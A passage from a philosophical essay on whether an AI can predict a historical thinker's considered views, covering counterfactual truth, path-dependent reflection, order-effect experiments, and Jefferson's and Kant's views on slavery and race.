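4. So it is false that she would have settled on fifteen.

This argument applies to almost any counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally." According to quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that all the air in the office would tunnel outside, so by Hájek's reasoning the sentence is false.

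Karen Lewis replies that when we say such things in ordinary conversation, we ignore possibilities like tunnelling because they are irrelevant. Hájek and other critics think this forces her to deny either that there would be any chance of tunnelling, which contradicts physics, or that something with a chance of happening might happen.

Another reply rejects step 3. Stalnaker holds that "she might not have" usually means that, for all we know, she wouldn't have, which is compatible with there being a fact that she would have. H. Orri Stefánsson defends a version on which some facts about what would have happened are basic, meaning that they don't hold because of anything else. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*. Alexander Kocurek takes a middle position, on which most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled rather than false, as some people think claims about the future are.

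Hannes Leitgeb sets a lower standard, counting a counterfactual as true when the chance of the outcome is high enough. But two outcomes can each meet that standard when their combination does not. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and Lisle would have had a 96% chance of accepting the limit and, independently, a 96% chance of being in good health that month. Then it is true that she would have accepted it and that she would have been in good health, but false that both would have happened, because the chance of both is about 92%.

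A predictor can avoid most of this problem by saying "she would very probably have settled on fifteen", since Hájek's argument doesn't apply to that claim. Adding "very probably" makes little difference when the chance of a different outcome is tiny. But if there was a 40% chance that Lisle would have sided with tradition, leaving out the number would be misleading, and Karen Lewis's reply wouldn't help, because nobody could call a 40% chance irrelevant.

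### What could make it true

Adams (1977) begins *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* by asking whether John F. Kennedy would have bombed North Vietnam if he had survived. Adams doubts that even God knows the answer. He was reviving a dispute from the 1580s, when the Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every possible free creature would freely do in every possible situation. Molina called this middle knowledge.

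The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story in the first book of Samuel. David is in the town of Keilah and hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand David over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. The Jesuits concluded that God knew what Saul and the townspeople would have done if David had stayed.

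Adams asks what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed there. If I predict that Saul will besiege the town and he does, the siege makes my prediction true, but in the story there is no siege. David's staying wouldn't logically guarantee one. Prior causes couldn't guarantee one either, because Adams and the Jesuits both use "free" to mean that prior causes don't determine the choice. Nor could Saul's intentions and character, because a free person can change his mind or act out of character. So Adams thinks they support only the weaker claim that Saul would *probably* have besieged the town, which he notes is enough for a prudent David to act on.

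The Jesuit Francisco Suárez had anticipated this move. He argued that if Saul would probably have besieged the town, then it is probably true that he would have, so anyone who says "probably" must accept that there is a truth about what Saul would have done. Adams answers that the probability belongs to the siege itself. If David had stayed, facts about Saul would have made a siege likely, and "probably" refers to how likely they would have made it.

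Suárez also held that such claims are true because each possible person simply has the property of being someone who would do a certain thing in a certain situation, and nothing else explains why they have it. Adams says he has no idea what such a property would be, though he admits it's hard to refute someone who claims to understand it. He finds Alvin Plantinga's appeal to possible worlds less convincing. Among the worlds where David stays, the one most like ours overall is probably one where Saul doesn't attack, since the rest of Israel's history can then go much as it did. If we count only similarity in Saul's character, we learn only what his character makes probable.

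Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the “Grounding Objection”*, thinks it far from evident that truths about what free people would do need anything to make them true. Others reply that these truths are no more problematic than truths about the future, which most people accept even though the events haven't happened yet. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, argues that the comparison fails because the two differ in significant ways. Adams's discussion suggests one difference, that the events described by truths about the future eventually happen, whereas Saul's siege never does.

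An everyday example bothers Adams most. If he had asked his butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher would certainly have sold it to him, and yet the butcher would have acted freely. Adams considers two answers, that there was a tiny chance of refusal or that the butcher's character would have determined the sale after all, but he isn't fully satisfied with either.

Adams does allow some unqualified claims about what free people would have done. In one of Plantinga's examples, a mayor takes a $35,000 bribe, and Adams agrees that he would still have taken it if it had been $36,000. The mayor did take a bribe, and the extra thousand dollars wouldn't have made that less likely. By the same reasoning, Madison would still have signed the bank bill of 1816 if it had reached him a day later. A claim that someone would have kept a view despite a small change is therefore easier to defend than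 a claim that they would have reached a view they never held.

Readers who think prior causes determine everything people do can reject Adams's argument about Saul. On their view, Lisle's brain and her month with the logs would have determined her conclusion. But that requires specifying every detail of the month, including which volume she opens first, and "a month with the logs" leaves many details open. If different details would lead her to different conclusions, there is no single answer to what she would conclude, even if each complete version of the month would determine one.

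### How the order of arguments can decide the outcome

Reflection is path dependent when its end point depends on the order in which a person meets the arguments. A small model shows how this can happen even when nothing in the person's reasoning is random.

Suppose Lisle believes three things, each with a certain strength between 0 and 1:

- *The principle.* The town may not confine people against their will if they have done nothing wrong (0.55).
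- *The practice.* The harbour should hold every ship from a fever coast, with its crew aboard (0.60).
- *The fact.* Many of the sailors on those ships have done nothing wrong and want to leave (0.90).

She can hold any two of these beliefs consistently, but not all three. Each argument she hears adds 0.10 to the strength of the belief it defends. After the first argument, she notices the conflict, drops the weakest belief for good, and keeps the other two.

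| What she hears before dropping a belief | Principle | Practice | Fact | What she drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defence of the principle | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.90 | The practice |
| The defence of the practice | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | The principle |
| Both defences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 | The principle |

If a clergyman defends the principle on Monday, she gives up quarantine, and the harbourmaster's defence of the practice on Tuesday comes too late to change her mind. If the harbourmaster comes first, she gives up the principle instead. She hears the same two arguments and follows her own rule correctly in both cases, but their order determines whether she ends up for or against holding ships.

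Two features of the model produce this result. First, the initial gap between the principle and the practice (0.05) is smaller than the effect of an argument (0.10). If each argument added only 0.04, the principle would still be the weakest after the clergyman's visit, at 0.59, and she would drop it whoever came first. Second, she never readopts a belief she has dropped. If she waited until she had heard both men, or reconsidered everything on Tuesday evening with both arguments in mind, she would reject the principle in either order.

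To predict what Lisle would conclude, an AI system would need to know how strong her beliefs are, how much an argument moves her, whether she reopens closed questions, and who talks to her first. It might learn the first three from her writings, but it can't learn from them the order of conversations that never took place.

### Order effects and reversed answers

Lisle is invented, and real people might be steadier. Philosophers should be among the steadiest, because they compare cases and principles for a living. When experiments showed that irrelevant factors swayed ordinary people's judgments about philosophical cases, some philosophers replied that the results might not carry over to experts, as Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes.

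Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by giving hypothetical moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics, and people outside universities. The cases concerned whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, whether it is worse to act than to fail to act, and whether luck affects how much blame people deserve. The order changed the answers by a similar amount in all three groups. It also substantially changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is quite close to what happens to Lisle, since a judgment that depended on the order went on to affect a principle.

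Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) followed this up with a study that gave people a chance to reflect, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*. They recruited hundreds of academics, some with graduate degrees in philosophy and some with graduate degrees in other fields. Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, the protagonist can save the five by switching the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the protagonist has to push or drop somebody into its path to save them. Some participants saw the switch version first and others saw it second.

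Each person also judged two cases modelled on Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people. Some participants read that one of the available programmes will save 200 of them, while others read that 400 will die under the same programme. The second group found the programme much less attractive, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

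Both the order and the wording swayed the philosophers at least as much as they did the other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce either effect, and neither did expertise on the issues in question.

Results like these set a minimum for how many people the order affects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of one group approve of the switch when they see it first, and 50% of a similar group approve when they see it second. Then at least 20% of people's answers must depend on the order. But each participant saw only one order, so we can't tell who those people are, and everyone else's answers may be quite stable.

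Researchers at Lund University used a magic trick to change people's opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and moral issues then in the news, then used the trick to reverse some of the views they had stated. Failing to notice a switch like this is called choice blindness. According to Medical Xpress (2012), participants often argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of their original position.

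Lars Hall concluded that either many of the participants had no real attitudes on these topics, or standard survey scales are too crude to capture the attitudes they had. If someone has no attitude, a predictor has no sincere belief to extrapolate from. But if the scale is too crude, the person may have a detailed view and see good points on both sides, which a predictor could in principle learn from a longer conversation.

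The reversals can also last after the trick is over. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found in two experiments, the first with 140 people, that people's political attitudes can change lastingly when they form false beliefs about what they used to think and make up reasons to explain them. So arguing for a position they hold only by accident may help make it their own.

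#### What this implies for longer reflection

A forced delay in the middle of a questionnaire is a very weak form of reflection, and none of these participants spent a month on a question they cared about. The cases were hypothetical, so a wrong answer had no consequences. The Lund experiments also deceived people about their own past answers, which rarely happens when people read and argue.

More time could help. Someone who returns to the trolley cases for weeks will eventually consider them side by side, as Lisle does when she waits to hear both men, and the original order may stop mattering. But more time also lets a person publish the view they reached first, defend it to critics, and choose what to read next because of it, which could entrench that view. The findings of Strandberg and colleagues make this possibility hard to dismiss. These experiments don't measure which effect would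 be stronger over a year, but they do show that being an expert, or pausing to think, isn't enough to make the order irrelevant.

### What a predictor can still aim at

A predictor could specify a single order and predict where it leads. This works when the user cares about a particular course of reflection, such as Lisle's meetings next week. But a user who asks what Lisle would think on reflection usually has in mind a range of reasonable procedures, which we can call admissible. Some of these may also differ in the background facts they hold fixed.

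#### Counting only what every procedure agrees on

One option is to call a view determinate only if Lisle would reach it under every admissible procedure. This resembles Stalnaker's treatment of Bizet and Verdi, where a claim is determinately true only if it is true on every way of making "similar" precise. Cailloux and Meinard's definition of deliberated judgment is similarly strict.

If both orders are admissible, Lisle has no determinate view about whether the harbour should hold ships, and an AI system that confidently attributes either view to her is wrong. But some things are determinate because they hold in both orders. She keeps her belief about the sailors, and she never keeps both the principle and the practice. A good answer would therefore be that she would give up either quarantine or her principle about confinement, depending on what she hears first.

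Whether a person's view is determinate depends heavily on which procedures are admissible. If Lisle has to hear both men before she drops anything, she always gives up the principle, so her view is determinate. There is a good case for that rule, because nobody thinks a judge should decide after hearing only one side. But a predictor can make almost any view determinate by excluding the procedures that lead elsewhere. A similar choice arises in theories of ideal advisers, which must specify what the adviser knows and how the adviser learns it.

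The test is also very demanding. If Lisle approved of quarantine under 999 admissible procedures and rejected it under one, she would have no determinate view, the same result as if the procedures had split evenly. Those two situations are very different for a family deciding about a patient's treatment.

#### Predicting a distribution

The other option is to give each procedure a weight and predict how likely each end point is. If a coin toss decides whether the clergyman or the harbourmaster calls on Monday, there is a 50% chance that Lisle keeps quarantine. If the harbourmaster lives next door and gets there first seven times in ten, the chance is 70%. If the thousand procedures have equal weight, the chance is 99.9%.

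This fits Adams's view that Saul's character could support a claim about what Saul would probably have done. It also fits a proposal by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, which Hájek (2014) discusses. She holds that our confidence in a conditional should depend on how probable the outcome is if we suppose the condition holds. For counterfactuals, she adds, this isn't normally the probability we would assign today. Some related theories use the chance shortly before it was settled that the condition wouldn't be met. For Lisle, that would be the chance just before she died.

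However, a forecast of 50% can mean two things. The forecaster may know Lisle's mind perfectly and know that the outcome depends on a coin toss, in which case only learning how the coin landed would help. Or the forecaster may know that the harbourmaster is coming first but have no idea how Lisle will react, in which case reading more of her columns would help. An AI system that gives a probability should therefore say how much of its uncertainty comes from not knowing the person and how much from the person having several possible end points. Yudkowsky's measure of unpredictability, spread, doesn't separate the two.

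The weights also need a justification, and it's easy to choose them arbitrarily. Suppose a third visitor, a sailor, defends the fact that many of the crew want to leave. If he comes first, the fact rises to 1.00, the principle is still the weakest at 0.55, and Lisle drops the principle. The three visitors can come in six orders, and she keeps quarantine in four of them. If every order gets equal weight, adding the sailor raises the chance that she keeps quarantine from 1/2 to 2/3, even though he spoke, if anything, against confining the crew. Adding him doesn't change whether her view is determinate, because some orders still lead each way. When nobody can say how likely each order is, it is more honest to list the possible end points, and what would lead Lisle to each, than to give a percentage.

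## What to hold fixed when a thinker is moved to another time

Harriet Lisle would have spent her month with the logs in her own port, among people who believed roughly what she did. But when people imagine Madison or Kant, they usually ask what he would think now. Somebody then has to decide how much he learns about the centuries in between and how much of him stays the same.

### Catapults or the atom bomb

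In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) compares the claim that Julius Caesar would use the atom bomb if he were in command with the claim that he would use catapults. Philosophers usually set the example in the Korean War. If Caesar keeps his ruthlessness but learns what a general knew in 1950, the bomb is plausible. If he is just as ruthless but knows only the weapons of his own time, he will use catapults. Quine thought that listeners have to guess what to hold fixed from the point the speaker is trying to make. For example, someone who mentions the bomb is probably talking about Caesar's character.

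Nelson Goodman had already described the general problem in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947). Take a dry match that nobody struck. We think it would have lit if somebody had struck it, and we reach that conclusion by adding other facts to the supposition. But the conclusion depends on which facts we add:

struck + dry + enough oxygen → it lit

struck + enough oxygen + did not light → it was not dry

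Every fact added here is true, including that the match did not light, yet nobody believes that striking a match would have made it damp. Goodman's remedy was to keep only facts that would still have been true if somebody had struck the match. He called such facts *cotenable* with the supposition. The match would still have been dry, so we keep that fact, but we can't assume that it would still have failed to light. However, "would still have been true" is another counterfactual, so we must already know how to evaluate counterfactuals to apply the test. Goodman recognized this circularity but didn't find a way to avoid it.

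It is easy to make the same mistake about people. Suppose we ask whether Thomas Jefferson would have freed the people he enslaved if somebody had shown him an excellent argument for doing so. He kept nearly all of them enslaved until he died. If we hold that fixed, we are assuming that even an excellent argument wouldn't have led him to free them, which may be true but is what we were trying to find out.

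The person asking has to say what to hold fixed. Otherwise the question may have no correct answer, as when we ask whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots.

### Three settings

Most questions about what a dead thinker would say seem to assume one of three settings.

| Setting | What changes | What stays the same | What Caesar uses in Korea |
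|---|---|---|---|
| More time | He thinks for longer and hears more of his contemporaries' arguments | The knowledge of his day, his values and his upbringing | Catapults |
| Modern facts | He learns what people have found out since | His values and his upbringing | Perhaps the atom bomb |
| Modern upbringing | He grows up now | Whatever he was born with | Whatever a general raised today would use |

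If the thinker is given only more time to reflect, the resulting view has a strong claim to be his own, because he starts from beliefs he really held and meets only arguments he could have met. This setting also best suits a time-locked model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date. It still needs boundaries, because "the knowledge of his day" could mean the books he owned or everything anyone alive had discovered. It also can't answer the questions people most like to ask, such as what Madison would think of the AR-15, because more time to think wouldn't teach him about later inventions.

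If we give a thinker modern facts, his new view still seems to be his own when the facts help him pursue ends he already had. A doctor of 1830 who wanted to stop fevers would still want to stop them after learning about germs, and her new opinion about quarantine would be her own, just as choosing the right box would be Fred's own choice. The case is harder when a value depends on a false belief. Suppose a man wants to keep the ranks of nature distinct, and we show him that nature has no ranks. We can no longer hold his value fixed, and we may not be able to learn from his writings what he would put in its place. We also have to decide which of his circumstances to keep, such as his debts, his office and his neighbours.

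Giving a thinker a modern upbringing replaces the source of most of his values, so it's doubtful that the resulting view is his. Goodman noticed that the answer to such suppositions can depend on how they are worded. If Goodman were Julius Caesar, he wouldn't be alive in the twentieth century, but if Caesar were Goodman, he would be. A boy born with Caesar's genes and raised in Ohio might have Caesar's boldness, but there is little reason to call his opinions Caesar's.

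One way to check how much an answer depends on the thinker is to imagine someone else in the same setting. After a modern childhood, Jefferson, Kant and Lisle would presumably all condemn slavery, as nearly everyone raised in modern times does. We would learn something about modern childhoods from this, but very little about Jefferson. On questions that still divide people who grew up recently, such as tariffs, a person's temperament might make a difference. But the letters someone wrote as an adult in the 1790s are poor evidence of how their temperament would have developed in a different century.

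### The historians' objection

Quentin Skinner thought historians had gone badly wrong by bringing modern questions to old books. One of his examples in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who made some remarks about the roles of a ruler and a people. Later commentators argued about whether Marsilius had a doctrine of the separation of powers, which nobody worked out until long after his death.

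Skinner's rule was that we can't say someone meant or did something if he could never have been brought to accept that description of it. To apply the rule, we have to predict what Marsilius could have been brought to accept, but Skinner ruled out descriptions that depend on concepts the person didn't have. His rule therefore fits the setting with more time, and under it we can't present results from the other two settings as what the thinker meant.

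A careful predictor can obey this rule. The claim "Marsilius would have liked the separation of powers if he had read Montesquieu" doesn't attribute the doctrine to Marsilius. Skinner would still object that the claim isn't history, and that we should do our own thinking about our own problems. He also warned historians not to assume that a great thinker's works must form a consistent system. A predictor that removes the contradictions from someone's writings will extrapolate from a more consistent person than the one who wrote them.

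Richard Rorty largely accepted Skinner's rule for historians but thought philosophers could also treat a dead thinker as a colleague who can learn from us. *The Historiography of Philosophy: Four Genres* (1984) calls this rational reconstruction and distinguishes it from historical reconstruction, which describes the thinker's views in terms that he and his contemporaries would have recognized. In a rational reconstruction, we might imagine Aristotle studying modern science and coming to describe his own physics as a mistake. Rorty saw no harm in this anachronism as long as we know we are committing it. He thought we want these imagined conversations because they reassure us that we have made progress and that we disagree with the dead for reasons they could come to accept.

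This is a good defence of arguing with Aristotle, but it doesn't help much with predicting him. The Aristotle of a rational reconstruction is reasonable and willing to learn because we imagined him that way, and the real one might have remained unconvinced even after reading Galileo.

### What the lawmakers would have wanted

Judges have a practical reason to ask what the dead would say, because cases come up that no lawmaker foresaw. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle advised filling the gap as the lawgiver would have done if he had known about the case. New York's highest court did something similar in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court ruled against Palmer, and Judge Robert Earl quoted an old legal digest that recommended imagining the lawmaker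 present and asking him whether he had meant to include such a case.

The lawmaker in this exercise learns one new fact and keeps his old purposes, so it is a small version of the modern-facts setting. However, a judge following the digest had to imagine the answer of "an upright and reasonable man". This gives the lawmaker, like Rorty's Aristotle, some virtues that the record may not show he had. Members of a legislature may also have voted for the same bill for opposite reasons, so they might have split over the new case or never agreed on any text that mentioned it.

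Ronald Dworkin suggested that judges should often apply the concept a law names, rather than its framers' views about what falls under it. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly, with some examples in mind. If one of them later persuades him that something he had thought fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. He gave them the *concept* of fairness, not his own *conception* of it, meaning his particular views about what is fair. Dworkin read the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same way. Its framers accepted the death penalty, but on his reading that doesn't settle whether the death penalty is cruel.

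A judge who follows Dworkin no longer needs to predict anyone's considered view, because she is looking for the correct answer to the question the framers posed. But she still has to establish whether they meant to hand down a concept or a conception, and the evidence may be thin. Jefferson's other writings make it hard to believe without qualification that he meant the concept when he wrote that all men are created equal, though his admirers would like to think so.

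### Moving their lips

In *What the Founders Would Say Now*, an essay for the November issue of The Atlantic, Fintan O'Toole (2025) more bluntly accuses the Supreme Court's originalists of pretending to read the founders' minds and so turning them into ventriloquists' dummies. "We express our own prejudices by moving their lips," he writes. To show how distant the founders are from us, he points out that Jefferson was confident that woolly mammoths still roamed the unexplored parts of America, since he couldn't conceive of nature letting a species die out.

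O'Toole nevertheless thinks the question is worth asking, and calls it a spur to critical thinking. Frederick Douglass, Abraham Lincoln and Martin Luther King Jr. all measured the country against its founders' words. He suggests that many of the founders might support Donald Trump's tariffs, because in 1807 Jefferson and Madison backed an embargo that stopped American ships from trading abroad. He also predicts that most of the leading revolutionaries would be dismayed to find women voting and holding office.

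These predictions help somewhat in distinguishing a forecast from a writer's own opinion attributed to the founders. O'Toole clearly doesn't share the founders' dismay about women, so he isn't using them to express his own view. The tariff example is less clear. He cites evidence for it, but he considers the embargo a folly, and attributing Trump's policy to the people behind the embargo helps him criticize both policies. The partisan AI videos of the founders look less like forecasts because they tend to echo their makers' views. The prediction about women also describes a first reaction, not what the founders would think after a few years of watching women govern, which would be closer to a considered view.

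Jefferson seems to have changed his mind about the mammoths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Jefferson* (2015) describes an 1823 letter to John Adams in which Jefferson, then almost eighty, accepted that some species had become extinct.

### Jefferson on slavery

Jefferson wrote most of what he published on slavery in the 1780s. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Query 18, he called slavery a despotism that corrupts the masters' children, who learn it by watching their parents. He hoped for "a total emancipation", with the masters' consent.

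Jefferson gave his plan in another chapter, *Notes on the State of Virginia Query XIV* (1785). Children born to enslaved parents after a certain date would be free. The state would educate the girls until eighteen and the boys until twenty-one, then send them to live elsewhere and bring in an equal number of white settlers. He wanted to send them away mainly because he expected white prejudice and Black people's memories of their injuries to lead to a war of extermination, and because he suspected that Black people were inferior in reason and imagination, though equal in memory and moral sense.

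Jefferson put forward the claim that Black people were inferior "as a suspicion only", and said that a general conclusion would need many more observations. But he quickly discounted the observations he had. He dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley as beneath criticism. He rated the letters of Ignatius Sancho, a Black writer in London, more highly, but suggested that someone else might have improved them.

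In 1814, Edward Coles, a young Virginian who was Madison's private secretary, asked Jefferson to lead a campaign for gradual emancipation. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Coles (August 25, 1814)*, Jefferson replied that time had only given his sentiments "stronger root". He repeated the plan but said he was too old to lead, and he urged Coles to stay in Virginia and not give up the people he owned. In *Letter from Edward Coles to Thomas Jefferson (September 26, 1814)*, Coles disagreed, arguing that only older men had enough influence to change public opinion and that Benjamin Franklin had done equally hard work at a greater age. Coles moved west a few years later and freed the people he had enslaved.

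In early 1820, Congress argued over whether to admit Missouri as a slave state. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Holmes (April 22, 1820)*, Jefferson compared slavery to having a wolf by the ear and being able neither to hold it nor safely let it go. He wrote that giving up his own slaves would be "a bagatelle" if it could bring about a general emancipation and expatriation.

Jefferson's conduct makes that hard to take at face value. According to Monticello, the museum at his plantation, he owned 607 people over his lifetime, sold or gave away more than a hundred of them, and had one man flogged in front of the others for repeatedly running away. About ten weeks after the letter to Holmes, he wrote that he considered a woman who had a child every two years "an addition to the capital". Monticello's *Jefferson and Slavery* reports that he freed two people during his life and five in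 his will. He died owing $107,000, and buyers at two later auctions bought more than 150 of the people he still owned at his death.

#### More time

Jefferson's own life partly tests this setting. He lived for about forty years after writing the *Notes*, with excellent books and correspondents. Monticello's *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery* concludes that he advocated the same plan of gradual emancipation from the mid-1770s until he died. The best prediction is therefore that, given another ten years, he would have kept the plan and kept waiting for somebody else to carry it out.

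Jefferson became less willing to restrict the spread of slavery, which counts against the idea that reflection would have made him an abolitionist. In 1784 he proposed banning it in the Northwest territories. By 1820 he thought that spreading enslaved people over a larger area would make them happier and their emancipation easier, and that Congress had no business regulating slavery within a state. He could have reconciled that last view with his 1784 proposal by pointing out that a territory is not a state. A man who visited him in 1822 recalled him admitting that he and Madison had been "sadly mistaken" to expect that ending the Atlantic slave trade would end slavery. Jefferson didn't replace the plan after learning this.

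So the record rules out two popular views of Jefferson, at least in this setting. One is that he would have come to see slavery as a good thing, but he never showed any sign of doing so. The other is that he needed only a little longer to free everyone and welcome them as fellow citizens, but he had the time, and Coles, a sympathetic critic, made the case for action to him directly.

#### Modern facts

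Goodman's problem of which facts to hold fixed is unavoidable here. If we tell Jefferson what has happened since 1826 but leave him his plantation and his debts, he still has a strong motive to find the new facts unconvincing. We can instead suppose that he has no slaves or debts when we tell him.

Jefferson would learn that his two main reasons for expatriation were mistaken. Most freed people stayed in the United States after 1865, and no war of extermination followed, although white Southerners used law and violence to keep them down for generations. Modern research doesn't support his suspicion that Black people were less intelligent, either. The record does support the prediction that he would still condemn slavery, because his condemnation relied on neither belief.

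It is less certain that Jefferson would accept Black Americans as equal citizens, because he also objected to mixture between the races. He told Coles that it produced a "degradation" to which no lover of his country could innocently consent. That looks more like a value than a forecast, and this setting is supposed to keep his values. But he had children with Sally Hemings, whom he enslaved, so his conduct and his letters give conflicting evidence about which values to keep.

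Scholars disagree about why Jefferson held his racial views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McColley, Miller and others regard them as rationalizations for owning slaves and living well, that Finkelman and others see a deep hatred of Black people, and that Levy, Burstein and others argue that he shared the ignorance of his time, including that of its leading naturalists. If ignorance was the cause, better information should correct his views, but if he believed in Black inferiority because it was convenient, he could have found another convenient belief. He did give up a cherished belief about nature in the case of the mammoths, but he had no financial stake in it. His letters of 1809 to Henri Grégoire and Joel Barlow leave it unclear how open he was to evidence about race.

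#### A modern upbringing

Jefferson thought that people learn mostly by imitation, and he had hoped that Virginians who grew up amid the Revolution's talk of liberty would turn against slavery. In 1814 he admitted to Coles that they hadn't made the progress he hoped for. By his theory, a Jefferson raised today would have no slaveholders to imitate and, like almost anybody else raised today, would condemn slavery without reservations.

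Coles, like Jefferson, came from a slaveholding Virginia family. In his first letter to Jefferson, he wrote that he had opposed slavery for as long as he had been able to think about political society and human rights, and that he had decided not to hold slaves. Growing up among slaveholders therefore doesn't by itself explain why the two men acted so differently. Perhaps Jefferson was distinctive in his ability to condemn a practice eloquently while living off it. If so, a Jefferson raised today might do the same with some current practice, but this is speculation that we have no way to check.

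### Kant on race

We mostly know what Jefferson's stated view was when he died. Scholars disagree about Kant's, so predictions about him start from different readings of it.

In the 1780s, Kant published his moral theory, whose basic principle is addressed to all rational beings. Kleingeld (2007), in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race*, shows that he also defended a racial hierarchy with white people at the top. In a 1788 essay, he claimed that people from Africa and India lack a "drive to activity", and he cited with approval an argument against freeing slaves. He had already met opposing evidence in a work he reviewed by Johann Gottfried Herder, who rejected Kant's concept of race and emphasized the culture and vigour of Native Americans.

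Kleingeld argues that Kant's views changed between 1788 and 1795. In *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism*, she argues that he endorsed colonialism until the early 1790s and that racial hierarchy was a crucial part of his justification for it. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) and the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he attacked the conduct of Europeans in their colonies, and on her reading he also condemned chattel slavery.

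In 2002, Robert Bernasconi found no direct call in the same late works to abolish African slavery or the slave trade, even in principle. After Kleingeld's article, he objected that Kant could have granted Africans some rights without believing that their capacities equaled those of Europeans.

Lu-Adler (2022), in *Kant and Slavery*, takes the criticism further. She breaks Kleingeld's argument into two premises:

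1. The later Kant rejected chattel slavery, the slave trade and colonialism.
2. If he did, he had become a racial egalitarian.

Lu-Adler disputes the premise about slavery, arguing that the key passages, where Kant says that nobody can give up their whole freedom by contract, are about people who agree to become slaves. The Africans on Caribbean plantations had made no such agreement. Elsewhere in the same book, Kant lists "black slaves" among the goods traded on the coast of Guinea and doesn't object. He had also made similar claims about slavery in lectures of 1784, when he still ranked the races.

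She disputes the second premise by offering another explanation for Kant's late criticisms. By the 1790s, he may have worried that colonial rivalry and the slave trade would worsen conflicts among European powers and make lasting peace less likely. He could have had this worry without thinking any better of Africans. She adds that printers reissued his essays on race between 1793 and 1799 with the racist passages intact, and that in 1798 he recommended a book containing similar claims.

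The 1784 lectures are a serious problem for Kleingeld. If Kant could say these things about slavery while ranking the races, saying them again in 1797 isn't evidence that he had stopped ranking them. The 1798 recommendation is also awkward for her, more so than the reprints, since authors often leave old essays alone. But Lu-Adler's explanation doesn't easily fit Kant's drafts for *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where he called the slave trade an offence against the hospitality of black peoples. That sounds like a wrong done to them and not just a danger to Europe. There is good evidence that Kant turned against colonialism, but only indirect evidence that he came to believe in racial equality.

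#### The three settings applied to Kant

The record supports predicting that Kant, given more time, would have kept criticizing colonial conquest rather than returning to justifying it, whoever is right about his reasons. On race, the prediction depends on the scholarly dispute. If Kleingeld is right, Kant had already rejected the racial hierarchy with the knowledge of his day, and a few more years might have produced an open attack on slavery. If Lu-Adler is right, Kant changed his politics without changing his view of Black people, and there is no particular reason to expect that a few more years would have changed that view.

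Giving Kant modern facts would narrow the disagreement about how his racism fits with his universal morality. Charles Mills, whose argument Lu-Adler describes, thinks a flat contradiction between the two would have been too obvious for Kant to miss. He concludes that the morality applied fully only to those Kant counted as full persons, and that Kant placed Black people and Native Americans below that threshold. Lucy Allais thinks that Kant's morality really was universal and that he failed to see the contradiction. Skinner's warning about consistent systems favours Allais here, though it doesn't prove her right. But on both readings, Kant relied on false beliefs about what people of other races could do. If he gave up those beliefs, everyone would pass the threshold Mills describes, and the contradiction Allais describes would disappear.

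That makes equality the best-supported answer in this setting, as long as Kant accepts the facts. One reason to doubt that he would is that he defended the hierarchy again three years after reviewing Herder. Lu-Adler would probably see a further obstacle, because on her account Kant never treated racial slavery as a moral problem in its own right and considered it mainly for its part in human history. A better opinion of Africans' abilities wouldn't automatically change which questions he thought were urgent.

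A Kant with a modern upbringing would presumably never have written the 1788 essay. Today's Kantian philosophers have, in a sense, already built this version of him. Allen Wood, for instance, wants to separate Kant's errors and prejudices from the principles on which Kantians now base their ethics. This is a rational reconstruction of the kind Rorty defended, and it may be right about what the principles imply. But we can't learn from it whether Kant himself would have drawn the same conclusion.

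## Telling pandering from sincere belief

Kleingeld and Lu-Adler disagree about what Kant believed in the 1790s, although both know his published works thoroughly. Another essay by Kant might not settle the disagreement, because writers may publish things they don't believe, for example to pander to readers or to conceal their views. Anyone who wants to extrapolate from a thinker's beliefs first has to find out what those beliefs were.

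### Why words may not settle it

Harriet Lisle's newspaper pays her the same to argue for a ten-day quarantine whether or not she believes in it. She thinks quarantine should last forty days, but she writes the column anyway. She would also write it if she believed in ten days, so readers learn what the shipowners want but hardly anything about her own view.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that a speaker may misstate her views even when she and her listener want the same thing. Morris's example is a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her other advice. She may therefore recommend affirmative action, even though she thinks it is bad policy, so that he will listen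 to her in the future.

In Morris's model, the truth is either 0 or 1, and the adviser gets a hint that is usually right. A good adviser wants the decision maker to act on the truth, while a biased one always wants him to believe it is 1. The adviser reports 0 or 1, and the decision maker acts. He then learns the truth and revises his opinion of the adviser, and they repeat this with a new question.

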